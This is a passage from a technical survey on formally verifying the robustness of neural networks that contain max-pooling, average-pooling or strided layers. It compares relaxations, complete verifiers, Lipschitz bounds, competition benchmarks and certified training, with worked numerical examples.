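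PRIMA, the ERAN verifier in the CAPM comparison, approximates the convex hull of small groups of units. MN-BaB adds branch and bound to PRIMA's constraints, which makes it complete. Joint constraints can often let a complete verifier finish a case with fewer splits. Xiao and colleagues warn that the number of constraints can grow exponentially in the worst case, and that these methods cannot verify large models within a day per input.

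Groups of pooling windows are harder to handle than groups of ReLUs. Three ReLUs have 2^3 = 8 combinations of cases and six variables, while three non-overlapping 2×2 windows have 4^3 = 64 combinations and 15 variables. With 100 contested units there are 161,700 possible groups of three, so a practical method has to choose a few of them.

### Joint constraints for a few selected units

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, add joint constraints for only two or three units from one layer instead of splitting them. They select these units much as a branching rule chooses what to split, scoring each undecided unit by how much the bounds on the network's output depend on its case.

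Each constraint adds or subtracts the relaxation errors of the selected units. With coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, at least two of them nonzero, there are 4 patterns for two units, 20 for three and 72 for four, which is why Shmuel and Katz stop at three. To tighten a constraint, their method bounds it separately for each combination of cases and keeps the loosest bound. That takes four calculations for two ReLUs but would take 16 for two contested 2×2 windows.

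They built the method into Marabou and used it once, before the search began. They tested it on 344 robustness queries about fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of 14,100 seconds per query. Marabou solved 301 with the selected constraints and 202 with DeepPoly alone. With joint constraints for nearly all units, it solved only 94 because computing the constraints took so long.

The method can in principle handle the maximum, and one of the six networks uses it. That network has 511 hidden units in six layers, of which four use ReLU, one uses the sign function and one takes maxima. The table gives the results for its 36 queries.

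| Bounds before the search | Solved | Average time when solved (s) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 18 | 6,742 |
| Selected joint constraints, up to 10 rounds | 18 | 6,138 |
| Selected joint constraints, 1 round | 18 | 5,607 |
| Randomly selected joint constraints | 9 | 34 |
| Joint constraints for nearly all units | 0 | – |

The selected constraints saved some time but did not help solve any more queries. Marabou solved fewer queries with randomly selected constraints than with none, possibly because of the time limit. If nine of the queries are easy and take about 34 seconds or less with every method, the other nine must have taken about 13,500 seconds each on average with DeepPoly. That is close to the limit, so a small delay would have been enough to push them past it.

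This is weak evidence about pooling, because all 36 queries concern the same MNIST image, at four perturbation sizes, and the network has no convolutions. Its other layers may also account for much of the difficulty. It is still unknown whether selected joint constraints help with the thousands of small windows in a convolutional network.

### When a complete verifier proves less

Xiao and colleagues compared MaxLin with three stronger verifiers (MN-BaB, α,β-CROWN, and ERAN with joint constraints) on a CIFAR-10 network called Conv_MaxPool. They used 100 images and five values of ε between 0.0007 and 0.0011. They ran MaxLin first with ordinary ReLU relaxations and then with joint constraints for the ReLUs. The table gives MaxLin's largest advantages over each of the three, which may come from different values of ε.

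| | MN-BaB | α,β-CROWN | ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLin: gain in certified accuracy | 9.1% | 9.1% | 3.0% |
| MaxLin: speedup | 14.1× | 96.5× | 23.8× |
| MaxLin with joint ReLU constraints: gain in certified accuracy | 15.2% | 15.2% | 6.1% |
| MaxLin with joint ReLU constraints: speedup | about equal | 9.5× | 1.9× |

The gains probably amount to only a few images. All the percentages are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the network classified 33 of the 100 images correctly. If so, MaxLin alone would have verified at most three more images than MN-BaB or α,β-CROWN, and at most one more than ERAN.

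In the last two rows, the difference between MaxLin and ERAN should come from the pooling bound, because MaxLin runs inside ERAN and both versions use joint constraints for the ReLUs. The other two verifiers differ from MaxLin in many ways, so those comparisons are less informative about pooling. Xiao and colleagues do not state a time limit for any of the comparisons, so it is impossible to tell how many of the unproved images would have needed only a little more time.

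A complete verifier can do worse than a relaxation under a time limit, because completeness only guarantees an answer given unlimited time. If the verifier starts with a looser pooling bound, it may need a huge number of cases to prove what a tighter bound proves at once.

Suppose a network has ten separate copies of the example window and is safe if the sum of y − 0.4x_1 over all ten stays below 31. MaxLin's bound, y ≤ 3 + 0.4x_1, limits each term to 3 and the sum to 30, so the proof takes one step. The interval bound, y ≤ 5, limits each term only to 5 and the sum to 50. Splitting a window lowers the limit on its term to 3 if x_1 or x_2 is the maximum, and to 2 if x_3 is. A verifier using the interval bound must keep splitting until the limit on the sum is below 31 in every case, which takes 21,891 cases. Planet's upper bound does not help, because it also allows y = 5 when x_1 = 0, x_2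 = 3 and x_3 = 2.

At 0.01 seconds per case, the verifier would need almost four minutes. With a few more such windows, it would run out of time or memory on a property that MaxLin proves immediately. Bai and colleagues ran into both problems when α,β-CROWN began to branch.

The remedy is to give the complete verifier the better pooling bound. The verifier can then prove everything the relaxation proves before its first split, and use the rest of its time on the images where the relaxation fails. The 2025 Ti-Lin paper used α,β-CROWN this way. Case splits and joint constraints therefore work best as additions to a tight pooling bound.

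## How does the choice of pooling layer change what can be proved?

A network designer can avoid the maximum by shrinking the feature map with average pooling or a strided convolution. Average pooling outputs the mean of each window. A strided convolution moves its filter two positions at a time instead of one, so it computes only a quarter of the outputs. Both are affine, so they need no relaxation and no 0-1 variables. But swapping the layer means training a new network, which may be more or less robust than the old one.

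### What the affine layers save

Average pooling, y = (x_1 + ... + x_n)/n, is a convolution with equal, fixed weights. Back-substitution can replace y by this expression without losing precision, and a mixed-integer program needs one linear equation per window. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) proves that average pooling maps an ImageStar, the set representation NNV uses, exactly to another ImageStar, so this layer never splits the set.

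The table gives the number of 0-1 variables for a convolution with 8 channels, its ReLUs and the step that reduces each channel from 24×24 to 12×12, before input bounds fix the state of any unit.

| Downsampling | For the ReLUs | For the winners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 max-pooling | 4,608 | 4,608 | 9,216 |
| 2×2 average pooling | 4,608 | 0 | 4,608 |
| Convolution with stride 2 | 1,152 | 0 | 1,152 |

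The strided convolution saves the most because it never computes the other three quarters of the values, though the network may lose useful information as a result. Pooling before the activation would cut the ReLUs to 1,152 for either pooling layer. As shown earlier, this order leaves the function unchanged with max-pooling, but not with average pooling. For the inputs 1 and −1, averaging the ReLUs gives 0.5, while the ReLU of the average is 0.

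### Interval widths

In the four-input example window, the average lies between (0 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25 and (5 + 3 + 2 + 0.5)/4 = 2.625, an interval of width 2.375. The maximum lies in [1, 5], which has width 4.

Average pooling outputs an interval whose width is the mean of the input widths, because its lower and upper bounds are the means of the input bounds. For max-pooling, let x_i, with bounds [l_i, u_i], be the input with the highest upper bound. The output's upper bound is u_i and its lower bound is at least l_i, so its width is at most u_i − l_i, which is at most the largest input width.

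The average can have a wider range than the maximum. If x_1 lies in [0, 5] and x_2 in [4, 5], the maximum lies in [4, 5] and the average in [2, 5]. One input with a high lower bound keeps the maximum high, but a decrease in any input lowers the average.

Averaging also shrinks the signal. At the midpoint of the example window, the average is about 1.44 and the maximum is 2.5. The interval for the average is 1.65 times as wide as its midpoint value, and the interval for the maximum is 1.6 times as wide, so averaging gives no tighter an interval relative to the size of the output. The next convolution can undo the shrinkage with larger weights, but these widen the interval again.

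In the first layer, max-pooling and average pooling can produce intervals of the same width. For an l_∞ ball of radius ε, and away from the image border, every output of a filter has an interval of width 2ε times the sum of the absolute values of the filter's weights. When all the intervals in a pooling window have the same width, the input with the highest upper bound also has the highest lower bound, so the maximum and the average both get intervals of that width.

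Back-substitution can make the bounds for average pooling and max-pooling differ again. Suppose a filter subtracts neighbouring pixels, giving outputs v_1 − v_2 and v_2 − v_3, with no ReLU before the pooling, and the three pixels are equal in the original image. Each output ranges over [−2ε, 2ε]. Their average is (v_1 − v_3)/2, which ranges only over [−ε, ε] because v_2 cancels. Their maximum ranges over [−ε, 2ε], but interval arithmetic gives [−2ε, 2ε]. The maximum is at a disadvantage here because it varies more (a width of 3ε instead of 2ε) and because its bound is loose by a further ε.

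### How much of a change gets through

A second way to compare the layers is by their Lipschitz constants, the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a change in its input. If the inputs of a window change by d_1, ..., d_n, the maximum changes by at most the largest |d_i|, which is no more than the l_2 norm of the changes. Adding the squares over disjoint windows shows that max-pooling never increases the l_2 size of a change. The size stays the same if only the largest input in each window changes and it remains the largest.

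If the n inputs to an average-pooling window change by d = (d_1, ..., d_n), the output changes by |d_1 + ... + d_n|/n, which is at most ‖d‖_2/√n by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The output of a 2×2 window therefore changes by at most ‖d‖_2/2, and by exactly that much when all four inputs change by the same amount. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) also gives Lipschitz constants of 1/√n for average pooling and 1 for max-pooling when the windows do not overlap.

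The advantage depends on the norm. The same argument with Hölder's inequality gives n^(−1/p) for average pooling in the l_p norm.

| Norm of the change | Max-pooling | Average pooling | Keeping one value in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| l_2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| l_∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column covers only the striding step of a strided convolution, for which *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* (2016) proves the l_2 case. The whole layer's constant depends on its trained weights. When changes are measured in the l_∞ norm, as in most of the experiments, average pooling has no advantage in the worst case.

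A small constant also doesn't guarantee robustness, because the layer shrinks the differences between classes along with the perturbations. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) criticizes max-pooling for this. If one image has an edge passing through a window and another has only zeros there, the l_2 distance between the two windows can be much larger than the difference between their maxima. The paper replaces max-pooling with *norm-pooling*, which outputs the l_2 norm of the window and preserves that distance.

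A small detector that decides whether a feature is present in a 2×2 window can be used to compare the pooling layers. Its threshold is halfway between the pooled values for "present" and "absent" (all zeros). Each entry is the smallest l_2 change to the window that can reverse either decision.

| Window when the feature is present | Max-pooling | Average pooling | Norm-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
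| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging divides the signal from a feature that appears at one position by four but the perturbation only by two, which halves the detector's radius. If the feature fills the window, averaging doubles the radius. With l_∞ changes, the first row becomes 2, 0.5 and 1, and the second becomes 2 for all three layers, so max-pooling is never worse than the others. Norm-pooling does best for l_2 changes, but it is not piecewise linear, so the exact encodings of max-pooling do not apply to it.

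### Larger windows and larger perturbations

With disjoint windows, the standard encoding has one 0-1 variable per input, whatever the window size. A 24×24 map therefore needs 576 of them with 2×2, 3×3 or 4×4 windows. Larger windows reduce the number of conceivable ways to pick one input per window as the maximum, from 4^144 = 2^288 with 2×2 windows to 9^64 ≈ 2^203 with 3×3 and 16^36 = 2^144 with 4×4.

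The bounds settle a smaller share of windows in advance. To estimate this share roughly, suppose the n unperturbed inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each can move up or down by at most w. The window has a dominant input if the largest unperturbed value exceeds the second largest by at least 2w. By symmetry, this gap has the same distribution as the smallest value, which is at least 2w exactly when all n values are. The probability of a dominant input is therefore (1 − 2w)^n.

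| Window | w = 0.01 | w = 0.05 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 92% | 66% | 41% | 13% |
| 3×3 | 83% | 39% | 13% | 1% |
| 4×4 | 72% | 19% | 3% | 0.03% |

Neighbouring values in real feature maps tend to be similar, so the largest values in a window are close together more often than in this model. But many windows after a ReLU contain only zeros, and if those ReLUs stay off for every allowed perturbation, the pooling output is fixed at zero.

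A larger window also shifts error from the upper linear bound to the lower one. If all n inputs range over [0, 1], the linear bounds that enclose the least volume are y ≤ 1 and y ≥ x_i, and that volume is ½ for every n ≥ 2. The true maximum averages n/(n + 1) over the box. With four inputs, the upper bound is 0.2 too high on average and the lower bound 0.3 too low; with sixteen, the errors are 0.06 and 0.44. A larger window therefore does most harm where the proof needs the lower bound. Large windows may explain some of the steep fall in certified accuracy on the larger PointNet objects, but an attacker can also move more points in those objects.

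### Overlapping windows

When pooling windows overlap, one input can be the maximum in several of them, so a change to that input can appear in several outputs. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) gives the Lipschitz constant of max-pooling as m^(1/p) in the l_p norm, where m is the largest number of windows that share an input. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) gives m = ⌈k/s⌉² for k×k windows with a stride of s, and notes that the literature sometimes overlooks the effect of overlap. The common 3×3 windows with a stride of 2 have m = 4, so max-pooling can double the l_2 size of a change, whereas average pooling over the same windows passes on at most two thirds of it.

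Overlapping windows also require more 0-1 variables. On the 24×24 map, moving a 2×2 window one position at a time gives 529 windows and 2,116 variables, compared with 576 variables when the windows don't overlap.

The bounds also become looser, because relaxing one window on its own ignores that the next window shares an input with it. Suppose the shared input b ranges over [0, 4], and two windows output y_1 = max(2, b) and y_2 = max(1, b). The true value of y_1 − y_2 is at most 1.

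- Interval arithmetic allows 4 − 1 = 3.
- Back-substitution with MaxLin's bounds, y_1 ≤ 2 + 0.5b and y_2 ≥ b, allows 2.
- A linear program with the tightest relaxation of each window allows 1.5, at b = 1.

With average pooling, the difference is (2 + b)/2 − (1 + b)/2 = 0.5 for every b, and back-substitution computes this value exactly. Interval arithmetic still allows 2.5, so an affine layer helps only if the verifier tracks the shared variable b.

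### Early and late pooling layers

The position of a pooling layer affects verification in opposing ways. Bounds usually widen with depth, so later pooling layers tend to have more contested windows. In the model above, if the ranges double from w = 0.05 to 0.1 between one pooling layer and the next, the share of 2×2 windows with a dominant input falls from 66% to 41%. An early layer has fewer contested windows, but its relaxation errors pass through more of the network. It also shrinks every later map, which leaves the verifier fewer units to bound. No published experiment seems to have moved a pooling layer while holding the rest of the network fixed, so it is hard to say which effect is usually larger.

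### Less robust, more loosely bounded or slower?

A max-pooling network with a small certified radius may be easy to fool, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose to show that it is robust. Either can happen even when the verifier runs quickly. Attacks help distinguish the two cases, because a successful attack gives an upper bound on the true radius, while a certificate gives a lower bound.

Boopathy and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison when they ran CNN-Cert on two versions of LeNet trained on MNIST, one with pooling and one without. The version without pooling applies the same convolutions to larger feature maps. The table gives averages over ten images.

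| Norm | Pooling | Certified radius | Attack distance | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | yes | 0.0120 | 0.1705 | 9.54 |
| l_∞ | no | 0.0273 | 0.1240 | 10.05 |
| l_2 | yes | 0.0654 | 5.1327 | 9.46 |
| l_2 | no | 0.2051 | 3.7831 | 10.76 |
| l_1 | yes | 0.1794 | 21.6101 | 9.45 |
| l_1 | no | 0.6655 | 22.2273 | 11.63 |

CNN-Cert certified radii 2.3 to 3.7 times as large for the network without pooling, although it ran slightly faster on the network with pooling. In the l_∞ and l_2 norms, however, the attacks needed larger changes to fool the network with pooling. Pooling reduced what CNN-Cert could prove, but the attacks gave no evidence that it made the network less robust.

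CLEVER, which estimates the true radius without proving anything, gives the opposite result. Its l_∞ estimates are 0.0714 with pooling and 0.1261 without. The second figure is higher than the average distance at which attacks succeeded, so the estimate must be too high for at least some images.

Boopathy and colleagues' LeNet almost certainly uses max-pooling. They do not say which kind of pooling it has, but Xiao and colleagues report the same CNN-Cert radius, 0.01204, for a LeNet in their max-pooling tests. Their MaxLin bound raised that radius to 0.0209. If the networks are the same, a better pooling bound alone closes about 58% of the gap to the version without pooling, so loose bounds would account for more than half of the original gap.

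The rest is still unexplained. The average true l_∞ radius is between 0.0209 and 0.1705 with pooling and between 0.0273 and 0.1240 without, so either network could be more robust. The comparison is also between pooling and no downsampling at all, rather than average pooling or a strided convolution. The results table doesn't list clean accuracies, so it is unclear whether the two networks classify equally well.

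### Tests with average pooling

The 2021 edition of VNN-COMP included one MNIST classifier with average pooling and one with max-pooling. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) gives the settings, which differ widely:

| Network | l_∞ radius | Time limit per query |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 0.02 and 0.04 | 5 minutes |
| Max-pooling | 0.004 | 7 minutes |

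The team that proposed the benchmark gave the max-pooling network more time and a radius five to ten times smaller. This suggests they expected it to be much harder to verify, but the competition report does not explain the choice, and these settings do not show whether it was harder.

With 20 images at each radius, there were 60 queries. α,β-CROWN settled all of them, with 53 proofs and 7 counterexamples. ERAN, VeriNet and oval each settled 58, so each settled at least 18 of the 20 queries on the max-pooling network. The published scores are not broken down by network. Even if they were, they would not show how much difficulty max-pooling adds, because the two networks were tested at different radii.

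Two other tools, NNV and Marabou, finished this benchmark with negative scores because some of their answers conflicted with those of the other tools. Marabou had 26 such answers in the whole competition, and its score of −2,260 suggests that nearly all of them arose here. There were only 20 max-pooling queries, so the conflicts probably extended to average pooling, which is affine and therefore easy to verify in theory but can still be implemented badly.

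*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* studied networks that label every pixel of an image. It found that they were more robust to attacks and easier to verify when they used average pooling to shrink the feature maps, transposed convolutions to enlarge them again and as few ReLU layers as possible. Because this finding combines three design choices, it does not show how much of the benefit comes from the pooling layer.

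Competition benchmarks have done little to fill the gap. The α,β-CROWN team left pooling out of its residual networks in 2021 "for simplicity". The table of scored benchmarks in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists max-pooling for only one entry, VGGNet16, which has 13.6 million neurons. A network that large tests whether a tool can run at all more than it tests how well the tool bounds a maximum.

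### Does average pooling cost accuracy?

The evidence on whether average pooling lowers ordinary accuracy is mixed, but the differences are small, so easier proofs need not mean a much worse classifier. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Outsourced Convolutional Neural Network Predictions* (2020) reports accuracies of 99.1% with max-pooling and 99.0% with average pooling on MNIST, and 74% and 73% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 gap shrank from seven percentage points after 10 epochs of training to one after 100, so a short training run would exaggerate it.

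*Multi Layer Neural Networks as Replacement for Pooling Operations* (2020) controlled the comparison more tightly, using the same initial weights and batches for every model, and found max-pooling consistently better on CIFAR-10. But in *Batch-normalized Maxout Network in Network* (2015), changing the first two pooling layers from max to average lowered test error on the same dataset from 8.78% to 7.85%. None of these comparisons measured certified accuracy.

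### Training for the proof

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including the verifier's bounds in the training objective. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation*, showed that interval arithmetic works well enough for this, although it is usually a weak way to verify a finished network. For each training image, the method takes the lower bound on the true class's score and the upper bounds on the other classes' scores, and computes the loss as if those were the network's output. Training then keeps the intervals narrow where their width affects the loss.

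This method applies to max-pooling because raising an input can never lower the maximum. The usual interval bound is therefore sound, and it gives the exact range when the inputs vary independently, so interval-bound training can use max-pooling without new theory. Bai and colleagues mistakenly list the method as inapplicable to max-pooling because they regard the maximum as non-monotonic.

The pooling layer changes what training adjusts. In the example window, the max-pooling output's lower bound depends only on x_2 and its upper bound only on x_1, so each training step adjusts one end of one input's range. This lets training secure a high output through a single input that is reliably high. With average pooling, all four inputs affect both of the output's bounds, so training spreads the adjustment over the whole window. It is not obvious which layer produces the better network.

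There seems to be no published comparison of certified training with and without max-pooling. Architecture studies have varied network size instead. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) trained CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers, and varied the width of the seven-layer CNN7 from half to 16 times the standard. Moderate depth and large width worked best, and widening CNN7 improved certified accuracy in every setting tested. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) still called CNN7 the de facto standard network for evaluating these methods.

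That study tuned each training method for clean and certified accuracy together and compared the best trade-offs. Plain interval training and CROWN-IBP, a variant that adds linear bounds, gave the strongest guarantees at high clean accuracy, while the newer methods SABR and MTL-IBP did better at high certified accuracy. A pooling layer could similarly look better at one setting and worse at another, so a comparison of pooling layers could mislead unless each version of the network were tuned separately.
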